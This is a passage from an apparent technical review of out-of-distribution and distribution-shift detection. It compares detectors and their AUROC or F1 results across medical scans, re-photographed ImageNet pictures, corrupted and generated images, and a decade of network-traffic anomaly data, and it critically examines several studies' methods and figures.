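A map of where each scan looks unusual might also help. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2024) extended the method to score small patches of a three-dimensional scan. The extended method found 83% of the simulated lesions in scans of typically developing children, and 96% of the regions it flagged were lesions. On the toddlers' scans, such a map could show whether the unusual patches follow developing structures or cover the whole image evenly, as one might expect from a change of scanner.

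### Children with brain tumours

A more recent test on children's brain scans gave a lower AUROC. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer network to tell two grades of brain tumour apart in adults. They fitted a normalizing flow to features from all five stages of the network. It distinguished 99 scans of children with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from adults' scans with an AUROC of 80.5. With so few scans, sampling error alone is about three points. All the children form one group, so the result doesn't show how detection changes with age.

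Lotfi and colleagues made the task harder in ways that Mahmood and colleagues did not describe. They aligned the children's scans to adult templates, which removed much of the difference in brain size. Their ordinary test scans also included 80 from a hospital that had supplied no training data, so a detector that reacted strongly to a new source would have raised more false alarms.

Results for other groups help to separate the effect of age from that of source. The AUROC was 59.0 for stroke patients, 60.1 for adults with tumours in sub-Saharan Africa, 62.7 for healthy young adults, 67.2 for patients after epilepsy surgery and 84.6 for patients with multiple sclerosis. All these scans came from sources outside the training data. The children's scans were easier to detect than those of four of the five groups, so the children's age, or the different form that tumours take in childhood, probably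 made detection easier than the change of source alone would have. The scans of patients with multiple sclerosis were easier still to detect, which shows that a difference unrelated to childhood can have a larger effect.

For the children and the African patients, features from the last two stages of the network worked better than features from all five. In the face sweep, by contrast, earlier layers helped. The difference may be because the tumour classifier was trained on adults of many ages.

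### How much worse diagnosis gets

A detector that flags children is most useful if classifiers trained on adults do badly on them. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) measured how much worse such classifiers do on children's chest X-rays. Their AUROC measures how well the classifiers diagnose findings such as pneumonia, not how well a detector identifies children.

Inácio and colleagues adapted eight pretrained networks using only adults' X-rays, in three ways that ranged from training just a new final layer to retraining the whole network. Every network scored more than ten points lower on children's X-rays than on adults', whichever way they adapted it. The best ones fell from about 92 to about 79. BioViL-T, a network pretrained on medical images and text, fell from 80.7 to 39.2, which is worse than guessing, when the researchers trained only its final layer.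 Retraining the whole network raised its score on children's X-rays to 68.2.

A model's score on adults was a poor predictor of how much its score would drop on children. After full retraining, CLIP scored 81.7 on adults, about the same as BioViL-T with a new final layer, but it scored 68.5 on children.

The adults' and children's X-rays came from different datasets, and Inácio and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of age from the effect of differences in how the images were made. Some findings were also rare among the children, which makes the averages less certain. When a hospital starts using a classifier trained on adults to read children's X-rays, the cause of any loss of performance may matter little at first, because the patients and the equipment may both be new to the classifier. A detector that responded to either change could warn the staff, but they would need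 to know which change it had detected before deciding whether to adjust a machine or stop using the classifier on children.

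## Lighting, camera settings and scan settings

The sweeps of faces, reviews and X-rays measured whether a detector responds to a shift, but not whether the classifier made more mistakes on the shifted inputs. A detector with a high AUROC might therefore still hold back mostly correct answers. Two newer image collections allow both measurements. One varies the lighting and camera settings of photographs, and the other varies the scanner settings of cancer patients' CT scans.

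### The same pictures at different exposures

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset by showing 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 classes, on a television in a dark room and photographing the screen. They turned two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), shutter speed (how long light reaches the sensor) and aperture (the size of the lens opening). Under each lighting condition, they photographed 1,000 test pictures with 27 combinations of these settings and 1,000 validation pictures with 64. They also took five shots of every picture on automatic exposure under each lighting condition, for a total of 202,000 images.

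Every setting has the same pictures, as in the X-ray sweep, but a camera setting changes more than a digital brightness factor does. For example, high ISO adds noise, and editing cannot restore detail that the sensor did not record.

Baek and colleagues list the accuracy of 11 networks at each setting. Sorting the settings by exposure turns these lists into a severity sweep. Exposure is proportional to

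$$\frac{\text{ISO}\times t}{N^2}$$

where $t$ is the time the shutter stays open and $N$ is the f-number, which is larger for a smaller lens opening. The table gives the accuracy of two networks with the lamps on. Its exposures are relative to a setting at which both networks do well. ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters and this version of DINOv2 has 1.1 billion.

| Relative exposure | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | DINOv2 accuracy (%) |
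|---|---|---|
| 1/250 | 1.6 | 44.6 |
| 1/31 | 33.5 | 84.7 |
| 1/10 | 69.3 | 92.2 |
| 1 | 79.3 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 53.1 | 92.2 |
| 25 | 26.4 | 77.8 |
| 64 | 9.5 | 48.8 |
| 655 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

At eight times the reference exposure, ResNet-50 classifies barely half the images correctly, while DINOv2 loses less than two points of accuracy on the same images. An alarm that would protect ResNet-50 users would therefore be mostly unnecessary for DINOv2 users.

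### A definition that depends on the classifier

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that whether a detector should reject an input depends on the classifier. If $f(x)$ is the class that the classifier chooses and $y$ is the correct one, the target for the detector is

$$z=\begin{cases}+1\ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } f(x)=y\\-1\ (\text{reject}) & \text{if } f(x)\neq y\end{cases}$$

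Inputs from unseen classes always get −1. An overexposed picture of a dog may get +1 with DINOv2 and −1 with ResNet-50. Unshifted inputs that the classifier mislabels also get −1.

Averly and Chao treat the two older aims, rejecting every shifted input and accepting every input whose class the classifier knows, as special cases. The first is right for a classifier that gets all ordinary inputs right and all shifted ones wrong, and the second is right for one that never misclassifies inputs from the classes it knows. Real classifiers fall somewhere between these extremes.

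Baek and colleagues adopted this criterion and, like Averly and Chao, measured performance on shifted images by F1 instead of AUROC. The threshold lets 95% of correctly classified ordinary images pass. Precision, $P$, is then the share of accepted shifted images that the classifier got right. Recall, $R$, is the share of correctly classified shifted images that the detector accepts. F1 combines them:

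$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 shifted images right and 400 wrong. If the detector accepts 570 of the correctly classified images and 130 of the misclassified ones, its precision is 570/700, or 81.4%, its recall is 95%, and its F1 is 87.7%.

F1 has no fixed chance level. A useless detector that accepts everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy, so its F1 is 88.9% when accuracy is 80% and 18.2% when accuracy is 10%. A falling F1 curve may therefore only mean that the classifier is getting worse. Comparing detectors at the same camera setting avoids this problem, but comparing an F1 with the AUROCs of the earlier sweeps makes no sense.

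### Older detectors follow the errors better

Baek and colleagues tested MSP, ODIN and three newer detectors on EfficientNet-B0, a network with about five million parameters. The newer detectors alter or examine the network's internal features. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before the network computes its logits, and ASH removes many of the values and adjusts the rest. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

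The detectors clearly separated the original pictures from images of textures, which belong to none of the 200 classes. They gave the rephotographed pictures scores across the whole range from familiar to novel. This spread isn't a fault in itself, since the rephotographed pictures range from good photographs to almost blank ones. A detector should, however, place the pictures that the classifier gets wrong at the novel end. MSP mostly did this, but ViM's scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

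The same pattern appeared when Baek and colleagues averaged the scores at each of the 54 combinations of camera setting and lighting. MSP and ODIN scored images as more familiar at settings with higher accuracy. The relation was weaker for ReAct, ASH and ViM, and ViM scored images as more familiar as accuracy approached zero. MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently had a higher F1 than ViM and ASH. But ViM did best on five collections of images from unseen classes.

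Accuracy approaches zero only at the brightest and darkest settings, so most of the misclassified pictures that ViM accepted there must be badly overexposed or very dark. According to Baek and colleagues, ViM detects features that were absent from the training data, whereas a change in light mostly alters the distribution of familiar features. A nearly blank picture may have too few features for ViM to detect any new ones. Monte Carlo dropout had a similar weakness on washed-out X-rays. MSP does better because a network that misclassifies a badly lit picture usually has low confidence in its answer.

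The results for mistakes held on three other networks, two of them transformers with about 86 million parameters. ViM's lead on unseen classes was less consistent, and it did notably worse on ResNet18 than on EfficientNet-B0. MSP has a natural advantage at predicting mistakes because it uses the classifier's confidence, which is an estimate of being right. Averly and Chao likewise found that MSP often beat newer detectors at detecting misclassified images, both ordinary and shifted. They also found that mistakes on shifted images were harder to detect when the classifier was less robust, which is when users most need the warnings.

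### Printed pictures under six kinds of light

A screen produces its own light, so the lamps had a limited effect on the photographs. Switching the lamps on or off changed ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.7 points on average. For *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed the 1,000 test pictures on plastic sheets and photographed them under six lighting conditions that differed in brightness and direction. They used the same 27 camera settings and again added automatic exposure, producing 192,000 images in total.

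The printed pictures were much harder to classify. Across the 27 settings, the average accuracy of 12 networks was 65.6% on the screen pictures and 21.4% on the printed ones. With automatic exposure, the averages were 59.8% and 34.2%.

The 2025 study also ran a more practical test of detector scores. The camera photographs each picture at all 27 settings, and the system keeps the image that ranks best on a given score. If the score tracks the classifier's errors, accuracy should rise. The table gives results on the screen pictures for ResNet18 and for DeiT, a transformer.

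| How the system chose the image | ResNet18 accuracy (%) | DeiT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.6 | 66.5 |
| Highest confidence | 73.8 | 85.6 |
| ViM | 53.4 | 74.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 53.2 | 74.8 |
| ReAct | 53.2 | 74.0 |
| ASH | 47.2 | 3.2 |

ASH's 3.2% on DeiT means it almost always selected an image that the network misclassified. ViM and the nearest-neighbour detector did better than random choice but no better than a single setting that the researchers had picked for its average accuracy. That setting gave 54.1% and 74.8%.

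Baek and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison of detectors on the printed pictures, so only the result for confidence carries over to those pictures. Choosing by confidence raised the 12 networks' average accuracy on printed pictures from 21.4% to 59.8%. A system that always chose a correctly classified image when there was one would have reached 77.3%. Baek and colleagues attribute the gap to overconfidence, but luck probably explains some of it, because a network given 27 attempts at a picture it can't recognize may still get the class right once.

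Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Measurement Plasticity* that a badly shifted image can get high confidence. Working with CLIP, they compared the mean and variance of each layer's features with those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. They kept the several shots that came closest and combined the predictions on them by voting. Accuracy was 87.9% on the screen pictures and 67.3% on the printed ones, compared with 84.9% and 65.2% for the best method that chose a single shot by confidence. Voting may account for much of the gain. Still, the result suggests that distance from the training data can help avoid mistakes when measured across every layer, and that ViM's failure needn't apply to all distance-based detectors.

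### Scan settings and cancer survival

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between detection and harm in a medical task. They used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer, taken between 2005 and 2017 to plan radiotherapy. A network used each scan to predict the patient's risk over time of one of four outcomes: death, or the cancer returning or spreading at the original site, in the surrounding region or in a distant part of the body.

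The researchers split the scans by pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. For each setting, the larger group supplied 1,200 to 1,541 training scans and 100 in-distribution test scans, and the smaller group supplied 100 shifted test scans. For example, slice thickness was 2 mm in training and 2.5 mm in the shifted group, and exposure time was 1,000 milliseconds in training and 1,831 to 2,289 milliseconds in the shifted group. The researchers trained a separate network for each of the 16 combinations of four settings and four outcomes.

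Accuracy here is the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs for which the network correctly predicts who has the event first. Chance is 50%. The first number in each table cell is how many percentage points this index falls from in-distribution to shifted scans. The second is the AUROC of HazardDev, Zhao and colleagues' own detector, for detecting the shifted scans.

| Scan setting | Overall survival | Local failure | Regional failure | Distant failure |
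|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 4.9 / 60.4 | 12.6 / 60.8 | 2.7 / 60.6 | 3.2 / 53.9 |
| Exposure time | 4.0 / 62.4 | 4.6 / 64.6 | 20.2 / 59.8 | 29.9 / 64.6 |
| Slice thickness | 0.1 / 54.2 | 5.1 / 53.5 | 16.3 / 52.3 | 4.6 / 53.4 |
| Tube current | 6.1 / 58.0 | 13.7 / 55.3 | 5.3 / 55.0 | 11.2 / 52.0 |

Every shift lowered accuracy, and none was easy to detect. With 100 scans in each group, an AUROC near 50 has a sampling error of about four points, which makes many of these individual values hard to distinguish from chance.

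Zhao and colleagues compared HazardDev with nine other detectors. Five of them (MSP, ODIN, energy, ASH and dropout) have appeared in earlier experiments. Of the other four, MLS uses the largest logit, GEN measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities, and DICE and SCALE alter the network's weights or features before computing a score. Most of the nine averaged below 50 on most outcomes. For overall survival, HazardDev averaged 58.7, compared with 49.7 for MSP and 41.4 for energy.

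The detectors fail because the logits have a different meaning in this task. The network divides the follow-up period into eight intervals, and its logits describe when the event is likely to happen. A large logit can therefore indicate high risk, whereas energy treats it as a sign of a familiar input. HazardDev uses the hazard $h_i(x)$, the predicted chance that the event happens in interval $i$ if it hasn't happened before. It subtracts the average hazard of the training patients, $\bar h_i$, and adds up the differences:

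$$\text{HazardDev}(x)=\sum_i\left(h_i(x)-\bar h_i\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues describe HazardDev as a deviation from the training patients, but the differences keep their signs. The training average is the same for everyone and doesn't affect the order of the scores, so HazardDev ranks patients by their total predicted hazard. A patient with an exceptionally low predicted risk gets the lowest score, however unusual the scan.

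HazardDev is also nearly the energy score in reverse. For overall survival under the exposure-time shift, energy's AUROC is 38.1, which would become 61.9 if the score were reversed, and HazardDev's is 62.4. The reversed energy score and HazardDev agree to within one point in 13 of the 16 combinations. HazardDev's advantage over energy therefore comes mainly from its direction, which works only if shifted scans get higher predicted risks. Zhao and colleagues argue that unfamiliar scans make the network predict higher risk. Sicker patients in the shifted groups could produce the same pattern, and the study doesn't describe matching the groups by disease stage. At a hospital with healthier patients, shifted scans might score lower than familiar ones.

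### Does easier detection mean more harm?

Combinations with larger falls in accuracy did not reliably have higher AUROCs. For HazardDev, the Pearson correlation between the fall in accuracy and AUROC is 0.258, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, is 0.050. Zhao and colleagues also found a weak relation for GEN and MSP. The exposure-time shift had an AUROC of 64.6 for both local and distant failure, but accuracy fell by 4.6 points for one and 29.9 for the other. The slice-thickness shift was almost undetectable in the network for regional failure, where accuracy fell by 16.3 points.

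Even the Pearson correlation depends on one combination, exposure time and distant failure. Without it, the figure is about −0.08.

Detection and harm may still be related despite these figures. If the 16 combinations were independent, a correlation of 0.258 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.3 and 0.7. The falls in accuracy are also rough estimates. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional failure, so a test group of 100 would contain about six, and chance could easily move the concordance index by ten points. Such noise can hide a real correlation. The study does show that a high AUROC for a scanner shift can't be used to estimate how much harm the shift does.

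The result also concerns whole groups of scans, while the ImageNet-ES comparison concerned single images. A score that fails to separate two groups of scans could still identify the patients with the worst predictions in each group, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

### Flagging every shift or only the harmful ones

Averly and Chao object to rejecting every shifted input because doing so throws away correct answers. In the exposure sweep, DINOv2 still classified 92.2% of pictures correctly at eight times the reference exposure, and a detector that flagged every picture would discard those correct answers. Such a detector would also hide the benefit of a more robust classifier, since a hospital or factory that bought one would get just as many alarms as before.

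The argument for flagging every shift is that nobody knows the correct answers when the classifier is in use. The classifier's confidence can be used instead, but on the book reviews it rose as the text moved away from the training data, and on printed pictures relying on it left many avoidable mistakes. An alarm for the shift itself doesn't depend on that confidence, and it can give a technician time to adjust the machine before any harm occurs.

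The model-specific criterion has another drawback for this purpose. It counts a lucky guess on a nearly white picture as an image to accept, and an ordinary mistake on a perfect photograph as one to reject. A detector can therefore score well by recognizing difficult pictures, without responding to the lighting. Recognizing difficult pictures helps in deciding which answers to trust, but not in detecting that a lamp has failed.

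Flagging every shift in scanner and camera settings may not need a neural network. CT files record all four of the settings that Zhao and colleagues varied, and the training and shifted ranges don't overlap. A rule that compared each file with the training values would flag every shifted scan and no in-distribution ones, while HazardDev's highest AUROC in any of the study's tests was 65.6. Image-based detectors are more useful when the file doesn't record the change, as with room lighting, or when the operator wants to know which predictions have become unreliable.

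## Small and large changes to ImageNet photographs

ImageNet-ES varied the light and the camera. Other versions of ImageNet keep the classes but alter the pictures, with changes that range from barely visible to drastic. Two recent studies have tested many current detectors on these versions.

Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, used four such collections. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. GenImage has pictures of ImageNet classes made by image generators. ImageNet-R has paintings, sketches and other renditions. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of digital corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five severities. Gabetni and colleagues call the first two near shifts and the last two far shifts. They tested 14 post-hoc detectors,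 which work on an already trained classifier, in this case the transformer ViT-B/16.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Most of the detectors came from OpenOOD, a public benchmark with standard versions of many detectors. In table cells with two AUROCs, the first is for the transformer and the second is for the ResNet-50. Only Gabetni and colleagues used GenImage.

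| Detector | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.5 / 58.5 | 59.2 | 74.7 / 78.5 | 67.0 / 80.5 |
| Energy | 54.3 / 58.6 | 53.2 | 73.7 / 82.5 | 72.5 / 87.0 |
| ReAct | 56.7 / 58.5 | 55.9 | 75.8 / 82.3 | 81.1 / 86.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6 / 51.7 | 59.4 | 75.1 / 69.1 | 86.0 / 69.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.3 / 56.4 | 59.5 | 75.0 / 85.0 | 86.0 / 87.6 |
| ViM | 57.9 / 57.3 | 56.0 | 76.3 / 84.9 | 87.1 / 87.9 |

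On ImageNet-V2, 13 of the 14 detectors in the first study have AUROCs between 54 and 59, and none of the 21 in the second reaches 59. If detector scores follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 58 means that the average score has shifted by 0.3 standard deviations. ViM's AUROC of 87 on ImageNet-R corresponds to a shift of 1.6 standard deviations.

For the larger shifts, the choice of network matters as much as the choice of detector. On ImageNet-R, Mahalanobis does 13 points better than energy with the transformer and 17 points worse with the ResNet-50. Mondal and colleagues tuned the detectors on images of unseen classes, as OpenOOD prescribes, so some detectors might do better with settings chosen for covariate shift.

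A few of the published figures look doubtful. In Gabetni and colleagues' results, energy, ASH and SCALE have the same values as each other on three different measures for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, but not for the other two collections. ASH and SCALE are supposed to change the features before the score is computed, so the results may have been mixed up.

Mondal and colleagues included two sets of generated images. Most detectors scored around 70 on pictures from Stable Diffusion. On pictures from BigGAN, an older generator, 15 of the 21 scored below 50, including MSP at 41.4 and ViM at 38.3. These 15 tended to rate BigGAN's pictures as more ordinary than real photographs. BigGAN may tend to produce typical examples of each class, which would be easy to classify, as the later book reviews seem to have been.

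### Detectors trained to notice the shift

In *DisCoPatch*, Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator, a network that tells real images from synthetic ones, instead of starting from a classifier. This training encourages the network to use texture and other fine detail that a classifier can ignore. At test time, DisCoPatch cuts many patches from one image and processes them as a batch, so the batch statistics describe that image.

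In Gabetni and colleagues' comparison, DisCoPatch scores 92.9 on GenImage and 90.6 on ImageNet-V2, more than 30 points above nearly all the post-hoc detectors. The GenImage score makes sense because DisCoPatch learned to recognize synthetic images. The ImageNet-V2 score is harder to explain, since those photographs are real. ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 may have scaled or saved their files differently. If so, DisCoPatch is detecting a genuine shift, but one that matters little to people using the classifier.

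DisCoPatch does less well on the larger shifts, scoring 72.0 on ImageNet-R and 77.7 on ImageNet-C. However, Caetano and colleagues report an average of about 97 over 14 kinds of corruption applied to ImageNet pictures. Differences in training or image preparation might explain the gap, but neither figure is reliable until someone finds the cause.

Gabetni and colleagues' own method, S-PUNA, learns from shifted images through positive-unlabeled learning, which needs a set of ordinary images and an unlabelled pool in which some images have shifted. S-PUNA first marks the pool images farthest from the ordinary set as shifted and the closest as ordinary. It then repeatedly adds to each group the images that lie near it and far from the other, and trains a small classifier on the two groups. Its average AUROC over the four collections is 98.2 when half the pool has shifted and 91.6 when 5% has.

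Learning from one shift doesn't always help S-PUNA detect another. It scored 91.0 on GenImage after learning from ImageNet-V2, but only 56.8 after learning from ImageNet-C. The method is therefore better suited to checking a month of incoming images than to judging the first unusual image that arrives.

### From a ranking of datasets to a sweep

These collections can be ranked from near to far, but the ranking is not a severity sweep because they differ in more than one property. ImageNet-V2 is not a milder version of the shift in ImageNet-R, so interpolating between ViM's 58 on ImageNet-V2 and its 87 on ImageNet-R would not show how it responds to photographs that look slightly like paintings.

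Which dataset is farther from ImageNet depends on the layer where distance is measured. Gabetni and colleagues compared the average features of each dataset with those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, using cosine distance, which is zero when two sets of features point in the same direction. In a middle layer of the transformer, ImageNet-C at its lowest severity is about twice as far away as ImageNet-R (0.071 against 0.037). In the last layer, ImageNet-R is farther (0.344 against 0.215).

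ImageNet-C does allow a sweep, because it alters the same pictures at five levels of severity. Gabetni and colleagues give only one AUROC per detector for the whole collection, but Caetano and colleagues report results by type of change and severity. From the lowest severity to the highest, DisCoPatch's AUROC rises from 91.4 to 94.8 for brightness and from 98.2 to 99.7 for fog, and it stays at 99.8 for random noise. For JPEG compression it falls from 83.6 to 78.1, so heavily compressed pictures tend to score as more ordinary than lightly compressed ones.

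Most of these curves are close to their ceiling at the first step, so the sweep misses most of their rise. Distances in the transformer's middle layer follow a similar pattern, jumping from zero for unmodified pictures to 0.071 at severity 1, then hardly changing, with 0.065 at severity 2 and 0.074 at severity 5. Even mild corruption may change these features a great deal, or the jump may come from something all the corrupted files share, such as resizing or an extra round of compression. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by putting uncorrupted pictures through the same file processing and scoring them as severity zero.

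### Degraded images in object detection

An object-detection network draws boxes around the objects in an image and names them. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested whether various scores could detect damage to the images such networks receive. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and corrupted each image at five severities, keeping the kind of corruption the same for that image.

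| Score | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.9 | 56.9 | 61.5 | 69.7 | 77.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.9 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| ViM | 63.3 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.9 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 76.3 | 78.9 |
| Gram matrix | 63.9 | 71.9 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| Degradation manifold | 88.6 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 95.3 | 97.1 |

Confidence starts near chance and overtakes Mahalanobis and ViM by severity 5. It came from a different object-detection network than the other scores, which may explain part of the difference. Confidence also has a weakness specific to this task, because the network may find no objects in a badly degraded image, leaving no boxes whose confidence could fall.

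The degradation manifold is Becker and colleagues' own method. It adds a small network that turns features from several layers into a single vector $z(x)$ of length 1. During training, the researchers apply the same sequence of degradations to two different pictures and pull their vectors together, while pushing apart the vectors of pictures with different degradations. The content of a picture therefore becomes less important than its condition. The average vector of clean pictures, $\mu$, serves as the reference point, and the score is

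$$S(x)=1-z(x)^{\top}\mu$$

The training and test degradations weren't identical, but both included noise, blur and compression. Real weather was a harder test. In driving scenes with heavy snow, heavy rain or dense fog, AUROC ranged from 64.2 to 91.0. Adding artificial weather to the training data raised the range to 71.9–97.3. Becker and colleagues kept only scenes with strong, visible weather effects, so drizzle or thin fog would probably be harder to detect.

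### Generated snow and the failure point

Digital corruptions are easy to adjust but often look artificial, and collections of real snowy photographs rarely come in graded amounts. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures with an adjustable amount of snow, fog, cartoon style or one of 11 other changes. For each class and each change, they trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of adjustments $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ to the generator's weights $\theta$. A scale $s$ controls how strongly the adapter acts:

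$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At $s=0$ the generator produces the ordinary picture. Raising $s$ from the same random starting point adds more snow to nearly the same scene. Dünkel and colleagues switched the adapter off for the first quarter of the generation steps, which settle the layout, so that the change would affect appearance more than shape. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and has 32,028 images at each of six levels.

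Because each picture comes in a series, one can ask when a classifier $f$ first gets it wrong. For a picture $X$ of class $c$, the failure point is

$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{s: f(X(s))\neq c\}$$

If a classifier labels a dog correctly at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, the recorded failure point is 1.5, although the true one may lie anywhere between 1 and 1.5. The recorded point stays at 1.5 even if the classifier labels the dog correctly again at 2.

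Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but many clustered around a scale of 1.5 for the cartoon style. They suggest that some classifiers switch to predicting "comic book", which is an ImageNet class, at that point. The ranking of classifiers could also change with severity, which an average over all severities would have hidden. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other networks at a low scale and worse at high ones.

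A strong adapter can destroy the object in an image, and a classifier shouldn't be penalised for missing an object that is no longer there. Dünkel and colleagues therefore removed any image that failed at least two of four checks. Two of the checks measure how well an image matches a text description of its class, and two measure how similar its features are to those of the unshifted version. On hand-labelled examples, this filter removed 88% of the images that had lost their class and 12% of those that had not. A filter that used only text descriptions removed 90% of the first group and 36% of the second. It discarded so many difficult but valid images that it made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was.

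CNS-Bench measures classifiers, but its images could also test an OOD detector. The generated pictures at scale 0 would have to serve as the in-distribution data, because if real photographs did, the detector might respond to signs of the generator instead of the snow. Researchers could then compute an AUROC at each scale. They could also set a threshold that 95% of the scale-0 pictures pass and record the lowest scale at which the detector flags each picture. The warning comes early enough if that scale is below the picture's failure point, for example 1 when the failure point is 1.5.

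The filter would complicate such a test. It removes images partly because their features have moved far from the original's, and a distance-based detector should detect those images most easily. The AUROC at high severities might therefore be too low.

### New classes without a change of style

Most post-hoc detectors aim to find new classes, but a test set of new classes often comes from a different source and also differs in style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) tried to remove the difference in style. They took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual 1,000 classes come. They excluded classes that overlap with those 1,000 or look the same, such as violas, which people can hardly tell from violins.

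Nine detectors were tested on 13 convolutional networks. On an older test set whose images came from another source, ViM averaged 88.9 and MSP 84.6. On ImageNet-OOD both averaged 79.8, and the best detector scored less than a point higher. Part of the advantage that newer detectors such as ViM had on the older set therefore seems to have come from the change of source.

A second experiment compared the two kinds of shift more directly. The researchers divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into subsets by their distance from the nearest ordinary ImageNet picture, using features from a separate network. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected renditions of familiar classes more easily than ordinary photographs of new ones. This is consistent with the scores below 60 on ImageNet-V2, because the covariate shifts in this experiment were paintings, sketches and other renditions, which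 are much larger changes than a fresh set of photographs.

Some of the sensitivity exists before a network is trained. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran detectors on ResNet-50s with random weights. Because these networks had not been trained on any images, the AUROC should have been about 50, as it was for ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors tended to score strongly blurred images as unusual, and noisy images and renditions as ordinary. Image statistics, combined with the network's structure, can evidently raise or lower a score even without training data.

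This sensitivity is a drawback for detecting new classes. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky replaced ordinary photographs with ImageNet-R as the familiar data, MSP's AUROC on this task fell from 79.8 to 48.0 and ViM's from 79.8 to 35.9. ViM usually scored a painting of a familiar animal as more unusual than a photograph of an object from a new class.

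## Anomaly detectors whose ordinary data drifts over the years

ViM became much worse at finding new classes when its inputs switched abruptly from ordinary photographs to renditions. A detector in long-term use also has to detect anomalies under drift, but its ordinary inputs change naturally over months or years.

### Ten years of network traffic

*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) tested 11 anomaly detectors on records of network traffic at Kyoto University from November 2006 to December 2015. Most of the traffic went to 348 honeypots, machines made to look like ordinary computers to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so almost all of this traffic counts as malicious. The ordinary traffic came from a separate machine that ran a mail server and a DNS service, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Each connection has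 14 features, such as its duration, the service it used and the number of bytes sent.

Dragoi and colleagues trained the detectors only on ordinary traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on other connections from those years and from two later periods. Each AUROC measures how well a detector separates attacks from ordinary connections in the same year, and the table averages the yearly AUROCs in each period.

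| Detector | What makes a connection unusual | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Far from the centre of a learned feature space | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
| Local outlier factor | Lies in a sparser region than its neighbours | 91.5 | 79.3 | 35.0 |
| Isolation forest | Few random splits are enough to isolate it | 86.1 | 75.3 | 27.2 |
| LUNAR | A network finds its distances to neighbours odd | 85.8 | 49.0 | 28.2 |
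| COPOD | Extreme feature values | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| Internal contrastive learning | Its parts fit together badly | 84.9 | 52.3 | 22.5 |
| ECOD | Extreme feature values | 84.8 | 44.9 | 49.2 |
| BERT | Hidden features are hard to guess from the rest | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |
| Autoencoder | A network reconstructs it badly | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |
| One-class SVM | Outside a boundary around the training data | 76.9 | 71.4 | 49.6 |
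| SO-GAAL | Resembles artificial outliers | 50.5 | 54.6 | 49.4 |

The average AUROC of all 11 detectors falls from 82 to 63 and then to 36. COPOD has the highest AUROC in the last period, but only because it no longer distinguishes attacks from ordinary traffic, while most of the others rank attacks as less anomalous than ordinary traffic. These are small models. The one called BERT has the same design as the well-known language model but only about 340,000 parameters.

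The averages make the decline look steadier than it was. BERT's AUROC stayed between 82 and 89 every year from 2006 to 2013, then dropped to 22.1 in 2014 and rose to 36.9 in 2015. Most of the change in the Amazon review results also came late and suddenly.

Looking for the cause, Dragoi and colleagues found that the two features that changed most in 2014 and 2015 were the type of service and the number of bytes sent. DNS rose from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. They also estimated the difference between each pair of years using optimal transport, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. By this measure, ordinary traffic from the last two years was far from the ordinary traffic used for training, while the attacks had moved close to it. Either change alone would lower the AUROC, and together they can push it well below 50.

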